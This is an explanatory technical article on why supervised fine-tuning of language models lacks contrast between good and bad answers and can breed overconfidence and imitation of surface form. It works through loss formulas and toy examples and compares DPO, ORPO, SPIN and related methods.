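# The limits of supervised fine-tuning: missing contrast, overconfidence and imitation of surface form

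## What does supervised fine-tuning train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a large language model on example answers. It starts from a base model, which has already been through a long first phase called pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text gathered largely from the internet. SFT continues the training on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with an answer that the model should learn to reproduce. People write some of these answers, and other language models write a growing share.

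Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a page with one quiz question usually has more. After SFT, the same model answers that the capital is Paris. Lambert (2025) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to introduce SFT, and calls SFT the simplest way to adapt a language model to its developers' intended tasks.

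### The loss, token by token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special markers such as the one that ends an answer. Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, has a text vocabulary of 131,072 tokens (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). At each position, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

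Suppose a base model is given the question about France and only three tokens can come next: "What", "The" and "Paris", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model will probably choose "What" and write another question.

Now a demonstrator supplies the answer "Paris." It has three tokens: the word, the full stop and the end marker. The SFT loss for this answer, in the notation of Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, is

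L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt, y_t is the demonstrated token at position t, y_<t is the part of the demonstrated answer before it, and π is the probability that the model gives to that token. The usual name for this quantity is the cross-entropy loss. With invented but plausible probabilities for the second and third tokens, the sum comes out as follows.

| Demonstrated token | Probability before training | −log | Probability after some training | −log |
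|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end marker | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Total loss | | 4.49 | | 0.84 |

Each training step slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the total loss. A model that gave all three tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Pretraining uses the same formula. According to Lambert, developers doing SFT leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers, not questions. They also use smaller batches and a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining.

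The earlier tokens, y_<t, come from the demonstrator in training but from the model itself in use. In training, the model predicts the full stop after "Paris" because the demonstrator wrote "Paris", even though the model would have chosen that word only 9 times in 100. In use, one bad token becomes part of the context for the next, so errors can build up. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and Yu and colleagues count it among the intrinsic limits of standard SFT, along with overfitting and limited generalisation.

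### What the lowest loss means

For a single demonstration the target is absolute: probability 1 on the token that the demonstrator wrote and 0 on every other. But different people answer the same question differently, and over many demonstrations the loss has another minimum. Write q(y | x) for the probability that a demonstrator gives answer y to prompt x. The average loss then splits into two parts:

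average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

The first part, H(q), is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how much they vary. Training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's, which is the average of log(q/π) under q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore sets out that minimising the SFT loss means bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to the demonstrators'.

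As a result, supervised fine-tuning can penalize a model for being more accurate than its demonstrators. Suppose that of 100 demonstrators who answer a question, 70 get it right and 30 repeat the same popular mistake. A model that matches them, putting 70% probability on the right answer and 30% on the mistake, has an average loss of 0.61. A model that puts 90% on the right answer and 10% on the mistake has a higher loss, 0.76. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it half of the time.

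The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or quality. If the demonstrator had written "Lyon", the arithmetic in the table would have been the same, with "Lyon" in the first row. Quality can affect SFT only earlier, when developers decide which demonstrations to keep. If they remove the 30 mistaken answers, q changes, and so does the target.

KL divergence is also asymmetric. The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero for an answer that the demonstrators sometimes give. An answer that no demonstrator gave adds to the penalty only by taking probability away from the answers they did give. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the result as mode covering, meaning that the model spreads its probability over everything in the demonstrations. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence, which makes the model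 more inclined to settle on some of the demonstrated answers and drop the rest. That version needs answers sampled from the model itself, which a fixed file of demonstrations doesn't contain.

### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning

The SFT loss lacks contrast, meaning a signal that one answer is better than another or that an answer is bad. Two other kinds of training provide this signal.

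The simplest training data that provides contrast is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score r. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two scores and is given by −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

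Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, usually the SFT model, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to that copy. Suppose β = 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. If training doubles both probabilities, the loss stays at 0.69 because the two ratios are still equal. The SFT loss on the chosen answer alone would fall by the same amount in both cases.

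Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model, again measured as a KL divergence.

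In RL, the model is called a "policy". Answers sampled from the model during training are on-policy data, and answers from people or other models are off-policy. SFT normally uses off-policy data, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) shows that it can be written as an off-policy RL algorithm. In this framing, every demonstration counts as a success, so the data contain no failures.

The methods differ in the information they provide. SFT gives the model the exact token at every position, but no judgement of the alternatives. A preference pair ranks two whole answers, but the better one may still be poor. RL scores each answer the model writes, often without showing which tokens contributed to the score. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI, adds that most prompts have many good answers, so training the model to imitate one can penalise it for others that are just as correct.

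### Where SFT comes in the training sequence

Developers usually combine these methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard order. The team hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team ran RL against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Contractors preferred the SFT model's answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and preferred the answers after RL to both. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

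Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models on the same demonstrations 16 times. The models were already overfitting after the first pass, judged by their loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The team therefore chose its final SFT model by reward score rather than by the loss that SFT minimises.

Apertus 1.5, a model from 2026 with a well-documented training recipe, was trained by Xu and colleagues in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The text part of their SFT data has 3.7 million samples, about a quarter of them mathematics and reasoning and another quarter multilingual conversation. Other open models wrote many of the answers. Training on these shorter texts made the model worse at finding information in very long ones, and the smaller model's retrieval score fell from 54.8 to 8.3. The team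 therefore added a second SFT stage with long documents. The smaller model then went through three more stages.

| Stage (8-billion model) | What the model learns from | Amount | Average, 37 benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, both stages | demonstrations | 3.7 million text samples, plus images and audio | 47.3 | 80.2 |
| RL | automatic checks of its own answers | 349,300 prompts | 49.3 | 85.8 |
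| DPO | the best and worst of 12 of its own answers, as scored by a judge model | 242,688 prompts | 54.8 | 89.6 |
| Self-distillation | written feedback on its own answers | 8,354 prompts | 55.0 | 90.0 |

IFEval tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions on matters such as length and format. The self-distillation stage has the narrower goal of agreement with a charter of principles that the project has published, and the score for that agreement rose from 56.8 to 66.7.

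The later stages clearly helped, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain SFT alone could have achieved, because the team did not try using the same computing power to train on more demonstrations. The gain was smaller, from 48.2 to 51.7, on six benchmarks that the team did not use to choose checkpoints.

A side experiment suggests that it matters which model wrote the answers, as well as how the answers contrast. Starting from the same SFT model, Xu and colleagues ran DPO once on a fixed set of answer pairs from a pool of 24 models and once on pairs generated by the model being trained (on-policy data). The IFEval score went from 80.2 to 80.0 with the fixed set and to 86.1 with the on-policy pairs. They attribute the gain to the on-policy data, although the two runs also used different judge models.

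Other developers vary the pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, RL, SFT and RL again. The second round of SFT used rejection sampling, in which the developers sampled many answers from the RL model, kept the best and trained on those. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe, which uses SFT, then RL, then two rounds of on-policy distillation. In the distillation rounds, more than ten specialised teacher models score the student model's writing token by token. This is still imitation, but it uses the reverse KL divergence and the student's own text.

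All of these recipes follow SFT with another step, and researchers suspect that three weaknesses of SFT explain why. SFT shows the model good answers without worse ones for comparison, so the model may learn only weakly to tell a good answer from a plausible worse one. SFT also pushes the probability of every demonstrated token towards 1, whether or not the model has grounds for that certainty, which may make the model overconfident. Finally, the model may learn the tone and layout of an expert's answer without the expertise, because they are easier to copy.

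## Why can training on good answers also raise the odds of worse ones?

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so when SFT raises the probability of a demonstrated answer, the total probability of the other answers must fall by the same amount. But answers that resemble the demonstration often become more likely, at least early in training. These can include plausible mistakes, which resemble a good answer far more than gibberish does.

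### How one update changes the other tokens

Take a single position in a demonstration. Let z_i be the logit of token i, π_i its probability, and k the token that the demonstrator wrote. The loss at that position is

L = −log π_k = −z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating the last term with respect to z_i gives exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is π_i. The term −z_k contributes −1, but only for the demonstrated token. The gradient is therefore

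∂L/∂z_i = π_i − 1 for the demonstrated token, and π_i for every other token

In vector form, this gradient is the model's predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" target, which has a 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 everywhere else. Ren and Sutherland (2025) derive the same expression in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and build their account of fine-tuning on it. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the demonstrated token's logit by the step size times 1 − π_k and lowers each other token's logit by the step size times that token's probability.

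SFT therefore does have a negative signal, but it lacks information about which undemonstrated tokens are worse. The softmax puts every logit into the denominator of π_k, so training pushes every undemonstrated token down somewhat. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) come close to denying this in *ORPO*, where they write that cross-entropy gives no direct penalty to the logits of other tokens because the loss multiplies those tokens' terms by zero.

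Training on a demonstration lowers the logit of each alternative token by an amount that depends on how likely the model was to write that token, regardless of how bad the token is. Suppose the model, asked for the capital of France, gives a probability of 0.2 to "Lyon" and 0.2 to "The", which would begin the correct answer "The capital is Paris." A demonstration that starts with "Paris" lowers both logits by the same amount, and hardly changes the logit of a nonsense token with a probability of 0.0001.

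SFT pushes down hardest on the mistakes the model is most likely to make, but the push on a logit can never exceed the step size, while the gap between two logits has no limit. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01, the wrong one leads by 4.6 in logits. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) looked at multiple-choice questions where the base model strongly preferred a wrong option, and found that such errors tended to be hard to correct during SFT, making convergence slow or unstable. The limit on the push may partly explain this. The remedy there was to continue pretraining on relevant text before fine-tuning again.

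A token's probability can rise even when its logit falls. In the earlier example with three tokens, the base model gave 0.67 to "What", 0.24 to "The" and 0.09 to "Paris". If a step of size 1 acts directly on the logits, the logit of "What" drops by 0.67, that of "The" drops by 0.24 and that of "Paris" rises by 0.91. The new probabilities are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. "The" becomes slightly more likely, although no demonstration contained it, because the logit of "What" fell much further.

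Supervised fine-tuning adjusts token probabilities only at the positions along the demonstrated answer, so it can also raise the probability of a worse answer that starts the same way. Suppose a correct solution to a mathematics problem has ten tokens, and a flawed solution shares the first nine but goes wrong at the tenth. If training raises the probability of each shared token from 0.5 to 0.6, the model becomes 5.2 times as likely to produce all nine. If the right tenth token also rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the wrong one falls from 0.4 to 0.32, the correct solution becomes about six times as likely as before, and the flawed one about four times as likely.

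### A toy model of a good answer and a plausible worse one

Training on one answer can also raise the probability of another that shares no tokens with it, because the same parameters help to produce both. This can happen even in a model with two parameters and ten possible answers.

Suppose the good answer G has a logit of s + 0.2c, the plausible but worse answer W has a logit of s, and eight junk answers each have a logit of 0. The parameter s represents what G and W share, such as the right language, topic and format, while c represents whatever makes G better. The factor of 0.2 reflects an assumption that quality is harder to change than the shared features. At the start s = c = 0, so every answer has a probability of 0.10.

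An SFT step raises log p(G). Its slope with respect to s is 1 − p(G) − p(W), which is 0.8, and its slope with respect to c is 0.2 × (1 − p(G)), which is 0.18. After one step of size 1, s = 0.8 and c = 0.18, so G has a logit of 0.836 and W has 0.8. Both started with a probability of 0.10. G rises to 0.184 and W rises almost as much, to 0.178, while the junk falls from 0.80 to 0.64.

If we instead take a step on log p(G) − log p(W), the shared parameter s and the softmax denominator cancel, leaving 0.2c. The step therefore raises c by 0.2 and leaves s unchanged. The probability of G rises to 0.104, while that of W falls slightly, to just under 0.100.

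The two steps moved c by nearly the same amount, 0.18 against 0.20, so SFT does learn something about what makes G better. It just learns much more about what G and W share. The difference in c grows later on. Once p(G) reaches 0.9, the SFT slope on c is down to 0.02, while the slope of the plain difference is still 0.2. (DPO's loss wraps that difference in a function that also flattens as the two answers separate, so DPO slows down too.)

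If SFT simply continues on G, the probabilities develop as follows.

| SFT steps | Good answer G | Worse answer W | Each junk answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.417 | 0.359 | 0.028 |
| 11 | 0.514 | 0.390 | 0.012 |

W peaks at step 11 and then declines. By then the junk has little probability left to lose, so raising s barely helps, and further progress has to come from c. After about 100 steps, G is near 0.8 and W is near 0.2. Longer training on G alone does separate the two answers, but W stays above its starting value of 0.10 until roughly step 240.

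SFT may also separate G from W in a way that doesn't help on other prompts, because a real network can memorise. We can model this by adding a third parameter, m, that raises only the logit of this answer to this prompt, so that G's logit becomes s + 0.2c + m. One SFT step now sets m to 0.9. G then leads W by 0.936 in logits, but only 0.036 of that comes from c. On a new prompt, m has no effect. The model has become much more likely to give either a good answer or a plausible worse one than to write junk, but it favours the good answer over the worse one by less than 4%.

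Training on the pair would have much the same problem, since one step on log p(G) − log p(W) would raise m by 1 and add only 0.04 to the lead through c. Contrast removes the increase in probability that G and W share, but it doesn't force the model to learn a general idea of quality.

RL can also make worse answers more likely. If a checker gives G a score of 1 and everything else 0, the expected RL update follows the gradient of p(G), which equals p(G) times the gradient of log p(G). At the start of the toy example, p(G) is 0.1, so the RL step is a tenth the size of the SFT step and in the same direction, and it raises the probability of W along with that of G.

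Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect programs while Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, went through RL after SFT. The RL method, GRPO, scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. Fewer than 2% of the samples were correct. The average log-probability per token rose from −0.127 to −0.107 for correct programs and from −0.352 to −0.286 for incorrect ones, an increase about three times as large. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of correct samples, which gave GRPO too little signal to distinguish them from incorrect ones.

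The same figures count against the stronger claim that SFT leaves a model unable to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Before RL began, the fine-tuned model already gave the tokens of correct programs a probability about 25% higher, on average, than the tokens of incorrect ones, though part of that gap may come from pretraining.

### What happens to real answers during SFT

Ren and Sutherland's formula extends the toy example to a real network. It gives the change in the log-probability of any answer after one small update on a different prompt or answer:

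Δ log π ≈ −η · A · K · G

Here η is the learning rate, and G is now the gradient derived above, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. K measures how similar the trained answer and the observed one are within the network, and it is large when parameter changes that affect one also affect the other. In the toy model, the good answer's similarity is 1.04 to itself, 1 to W and 0 to the junk. A keeps the probabilities summing to 1.

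Ren and Sutherland first illustrate this with a small network that learns to read handwritten digits. Training the network on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. Its predictions for images that look nothing like a 4 hardly change. Ren and Sutherland describe the same two effects in language models. Similarity raises the probability of related answers along with that of the demonstration, while normalisation lowers the probability of everything else. Whether a given answer becomes more or less likely depends on which effect is stronger at the time.

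To test this, they fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets. SFT used only the chosen answers. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared a range of other answers and measured how likely the model was to give each one after every 100 training examples, over several passes through the data.

| Answer to the probe prompt | Its probability during SFT |
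|---|---|
| The chosen answer | rises throughout |
| The rejected answer | rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen answer | rise slightly, then fall |
| The chosen answer to a question from the test set | rises slightly, then falls |
| An unrelated English sentence | rises slightly, then falls, turning earlier |
| The chosen answer with its words shuffled | falls throughout |
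| The chosen answer to a different training question | rises throughout, but more slowly |

The rejected answers follow the same path as W in the toy model. Early in training, the demonstrations pull their probability up. As the model fits the demonstrations better, the gradient shrinks and this pull weakens, until the downward push is stronger. The shuffled words are so unlike normal text that they get almost no upward pull, so their probability falls from the start. The overall pattern held for all five models whose results the paper compares.

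The probability of answers to other training questions keeps rising because the model trains on those answers directly, though under different prompts. The model therefore becomes more likely to answer one question with material from another, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is one source of hallucination.

The experiment also suggests that similarity depends more on format than on meaning. Answers written by ChatGPT all had very similar effects on the model, even when their meanings were unrelated. Rephrasings that kept the chosen answer's format but changed its meaning usually had a higher probability than those that kept the meaning but changed the format. If this holds more generally, SFT is likely to raise the probability of wrong answers that are formatted like the right ones.

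Training still separated better answers from worse ones slightly. Rephrasings of the chosen answer lost probability more slowly than the model's original answer did, while rephrasings of the rejected answer lost it about as fast. Training on the rejected answers instead reversed the pattern. So the model was learning something about the kind of answer it trained on, beyond the exact wording, but which kind it favored depended entirely on the choice of training answers.

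These are all small models, and the analysis assumes that the relative similarity between answers stays fairly stable during training, which the researchers could check only approximately for language models. The probabilities are also tiny. In one run, the average log-probability of the chosen answers rose from about −130 to −90, but even −90 is a probability of about 10^−39, so the model will practically never write such an answer word for word. We can use these measurements to see which kinds of text the training favours, but not to tell directly how often the model makes mistakes.

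Hong and colleagues ran a similar but simpler test as a pilot study for ORPO, a method that adds a penalty for rejected answers to the SFT loss. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues with human preference labels, and recorded the log-probability of the rejected answers in each batch throughout training. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and the rejected answers sometimes ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Hong and colleagues did not see the later fall that Ren and Sutherland found.

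The two results probably show different stages of the same process. Ren and Sutherland took their probe prompts from a training set of only 5,000 examples and went through it several times, so the model could fit the chosen answers to those exact prompts. Hong and colleagues measured each batch as it came up, and in their main experiments SFT made a single pass over the data. If the pilot did the same, every prompt was new to the model, so there was no memorised answer to push the rejected one down and only the increase shared by both answers remained.

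This would also mean that we can infer little about new prompts from the later fall in rejected answers. Ren and Sutherland have some evidence on that point. When they repeated their measurements with prompts from the test set, the pull was generally weaker. Of the answer types they compared, the chosen answer's behaviour differed most between training and test prompts, so a good part of its rise came from training on that particular prompt.

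In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested most directly whether SFT on preferred answers helps a model rank them above rejected ones. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred answers and found no significant increase in ranking accuracy on public preference datasets, using held-out pairs where available. They did not find this surprising, because the training data contain no information about the relative quality of the two answers.

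That explanation is plausible, but the result can't establish it. Chen and colleagues found that most of the models they tested that were trained with RL or DPO also had a ranking accuracy below 60%, so adding contrast did not fix the problem. The low accuracy is partly due to the measure itself. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a longer answer tends to have a lower probability, and the preferred answer is usually the longer one. Correcting for length raises the accuracy of the preference-trained models from around 41% to around 54%, which is still close to the 50% expected by chance.

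### Using the model's own answers as the bad examples

The model itself could supply the bad examples that SFT lacks. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does this without new labels. It treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one, assuming the demonstrator's answer is better.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple, linear version of this method is just SFT. Its loss is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, without the curved function that DPO puts around it. One part of the update raises the log-probability of the demonstration, exactly as SFT does. The other part lowers the log-probability of the model's own samples, but it averages to zero.

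The proof is short. For a given prompt, the average change from the samples is

Σ_y π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ_y π(y) · ∇π(y) / π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

In the toy model, pushing down all of the samples also leaves s unchanged on average. At the start, the model samples G and W with a probability of 0.1 each and junk with a probability of 0.8. Raising G or W would change s with a slope of 0.8, and raising a junk answer would change it with a slope of −0.2. The average slope is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so the decreases in s from pushing down G and W cancel the increases from pushing down junk.

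Swamy and colleagues compare pushing equally on everything the model writes to RL in which every answer gets the same score, which provides no basis for changing the model. SFT's gradient already pushes against the model's samples through the softmax's predicted probabilities. Linear SPIN draws actual samples and pushes against them a second time, but because nothing marks some as worse than others, this second push has no direction.

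The theorem does not cover every version of SPIN. The equality holds on average, so a finite number of samples adds noise. It also requires samples from the current model. If training continues for many steps on samples from an older copy, the terms no longer cancel exactly. If the loss applies a curved function to the difference, as DPO does, it weights each pair by how far apart the model already places the two answers, which can change the course of training. But this weighting doesn't measure the quality of the sampled answer, which the method labels as rejected even when it is as good as the demonstration or better.

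### Can enough good answers make up for missing contrast?

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, SFT recovers the demonstrators' distribution. If the demonstrators never give the worse answer W, the model learns from W's absence in the data not to give it either. The stronger claim sometimes made against SFT, that imitation cannot teach a model to tell good answers from bad ones, is therefore false under these conditions.

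But the model also reproduces the demonstrators' bad answers, like the popular mistake in the earlier example, and filtering the data by preference doesn't necessarily remove them all. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that when a model has at least three possible answers to a prompt, at least one of them will neither beat all of the others nor lose to all of them. It concludes that there is a limit to how much SFT can improve a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people or a judge prefer its answers. The toy model shows how such in-between answers get into the training data. If each of its ten answers is compared once with every other, G wins all nine of its comparisons and W wins eight, losing only to G. A developer who uses the winning answer from each comparison for SFT will train on W almost as often as on G. The list of winners no longer includes the information,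 present in the original pairs, that G is better than W.

With limited data, the absence of an answer is also weak evidence against it. If a demonstrator would give W to a certain prompt 30% of the time, a single demonstration will omit W 70% of the time, so one good answer is little evidence about whether W is acceptable. Ten answers from the same demonstrator to the same prompt would all omit W only about 3% of the time, so its absence from all ten would be much stronger evidence. But if a dataset has one answer per prompt, the model has to pool the evidence across prompts, which works only if it recognises what the missing answers have in common. A single labelled pair marks G as better than W directly, without requiring this inference.

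Limited capacity causes a different problem. Suppose there are two ways to walk to a station, left then right or right then left, and half of the demonstrators describe each. A model too simple to connect the second turn with the first minimizes the SFT loss by saying "left" half of the time at each turn. It then gives each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, so half of its directions are wrong, even though no demonstrator gave wrong directions.

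The model could have been right every time by always describing the same route, but its SFT loss would then be infinite, because it would give zero probability to the other route, which half of the demonstrations describe. The loss for the mixture is only 1.39. This is mode covering again, also known as mass covering. Under the reverse KL divergence, the model that always describes one correct route scores better than the mixture. Its divergence is 0.69, while the mixture's is infinite because the mixture includes directions that the demonstrators never give.

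A language model reads its own first turn before it writes the second, so this example wouldn't be a problem for it. But the same thing can happen with any distinction the model fails to represent, such as the one between a valid proof step and an invalid one that looks like it. A model that can't distinguish the two can't assign probability to the valid step without also assigning some to the invalid one.

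Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that mass covering makes SFT better suited to closed-ended tasks. For open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers, Sun recommends adversarial training. This trains a second network to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers, and trains the model to produce answers that the second network classifies as demonstrations. Like SPIN, the method uses only demonstrations and samples, but it gives different samples different scores, so the push against them doesn't cancel out as it does in linear SPIN. The scores measure how closely a sample resembles a demonstration, so they are only as good a guide to quality as the demonstrations are.

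In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study prompts that have many correct answers, where the learner needs to produce only one. In the simplest version, the learner sees only correct demonstrations. The paper examines what the learner must assume to succeed.

If we assume that the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a fairly small set of possible behaviours, minimising the SFT loss works well. The learner's shortfall compared with the demonstrator is then roughly proportional to the logarithm of the size of that set, divided by the number of demonstrations.

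The other assumption is that only the rule for what counts as correct is simple. This is weaker, because a demonstrator who follows a simple rule can still choose among the correct answers in many ways. If ten prompts have 20 correct answers each under one fixed rule, there are about 10^60 possible demonstrators, even counting only those who pick at random from some subset of the correct answers to each prompt. Joshi and colleagues prove that minimising the SFT loss can fail under this assumption, even though every demonstration is correct. Minimising the loss trains the learner to match how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers, which may be too complicated to learn and isn't needed to answer correctly.

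They also prove that a different learning method succeeds under the same assumption and from the same data. Its guarantee depends on the number of candidate rules, not on the number of possible or correct answers. It needs no preference pairs, scores or examples of bad answers. Each correct demonstration gives information about the rule by eliminating every candidate that would classify it as wrong.

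So at least in this setting, the failure comes from the SFT loss and not from the demonstrations. But the learner must start with a set of candidate rules that contains the true one, and nobody can write down a short list for a standard as vague as helpfulness. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating all the possible settings of a neural network that scores answers as the candidates. The demonstrations needed for the guarantee scale with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm can be as high as 32 per network parameter, or 32 billion for a scorer with a billion parameters. A guarantee that needs data on that scale has no practical use, since even the large SFT dataset for Apertus 1.5 has only 3.7 million text samples. Neural networks often learn from far less data than such worst-case bounds require, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

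## What does training on bad answers add?

A developer with a set of preference pairs can discard the rejected answers and run SFT on the chosen ones, or train on both with a method such as DPO. The chosen answers are the same either way, so the difference in results shows what the rejected answers contribute. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, on problems ranging from toy examples to realistic preference data. They use the term "negative gradient" for a deliberate push to lower the probability of particular answers. DPO and most forms of RL have one, while SFT on the chosen answers doesn't.

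The first experiments used artificial preferences about length, so the quality of each answer could be measured exactly. When the labels favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, DPO did much better than SFT. When the labels favoured answers of average length, which the model already tended to write, the two methods did about equally well. So the rejected answers helped mainly when the model had to change its usual behaviour a lot.

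DPO also did better on two more realistic preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, with models of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. In these tests, reward models judged the answers in place of humans. On held-out pairs, SFT left almost no gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, while DPO widened it. Fresh samples from the model helped most when good answers were rare. In the length experiments with rare good answers, the best method ran DPO on fresh samples that a reward model had ranked.

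### Adding contrast to SFT itself

Because Hong and colleagues built ORPO's penalty for rejected answers into the SFT loss, the method needs no second training stage and no frozen copy of the model. The loss is

L = L_SFT − λ log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) ), where odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

Here p(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.25 and p(y) starts at 0.5 for both the chosen and the rejected answer. The SFT part of the loss is 0.69 per token and the penalty is 0.17. If training raises both answers to 0.6, the SFT part falls to 0.51 but the penalty stays at 0.17. If it instead raises the chosen answer to 0.6 and lowers the rejected one to 0.4, the penalty also falls, to 0.09.

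Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, using AlpacaEval. This benchmark measures how often a GPT-4 model rates the tested model's answers above those of a reference model. The reference is an older OpenAI model in version 1.0 and GPT-4 in version 2.0.

| Training of Phi-2 | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.37% | 0.11% |
| SFT, then DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% |
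| ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% |

This comparison probably overstates the value of the rejected answers. The SFT baseline made one pass over the data, and DPO then ran for up to three. ORPO ran for up to ten, and the team kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. Because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss, the ORPO model may have had several times as much ordinary SFT as the baseline. A fair test would also have run SFT alone for up to ten passes. Another problem with the baselines is that Llama-2, after the same SFT and DPO stages, produced answers that the team could not evaluate.

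ORPO's advantage is smaller against a stronger baseline. Mistral 7B scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after ORPO, against 10.99% for Zephyr β, which another team trained from the same base model with SFT and DPO. The Mistral run used a λ of only 0.1. In a separate test of that setting, the probability of the rejected answers did not fall during training and stayed close to that of the chosen answers. ORPO can therefore produce a good model with very little suppression of bad answers, which suggests that much of its success comes from the SFT part.

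Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, provide a better-matched comparison. Their method, discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), uses the model's own outputs as the bad answers. They motivate it with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, to which the right and wrong answers can share every token except the last. In its simplest form, the DFT loss is

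L = −log π(y | x) + τ log Σ π(y′ | x)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over every possible answer y′. If τ = 1, the probabilities sum to 1, the second term is zero, and DFT is just SFT. If τ is smaller, the second term pushes disproportionately hard on the likeliest answers. At τ = 0.5, for example, an answer that is three times as likely as another gets nine times the push. Summing over every possible answer is impossible, so Guo and colleagues estimate the sum from a few samples. For general instruction following, they drew these samples from the base model after telling it to be unhelpful.

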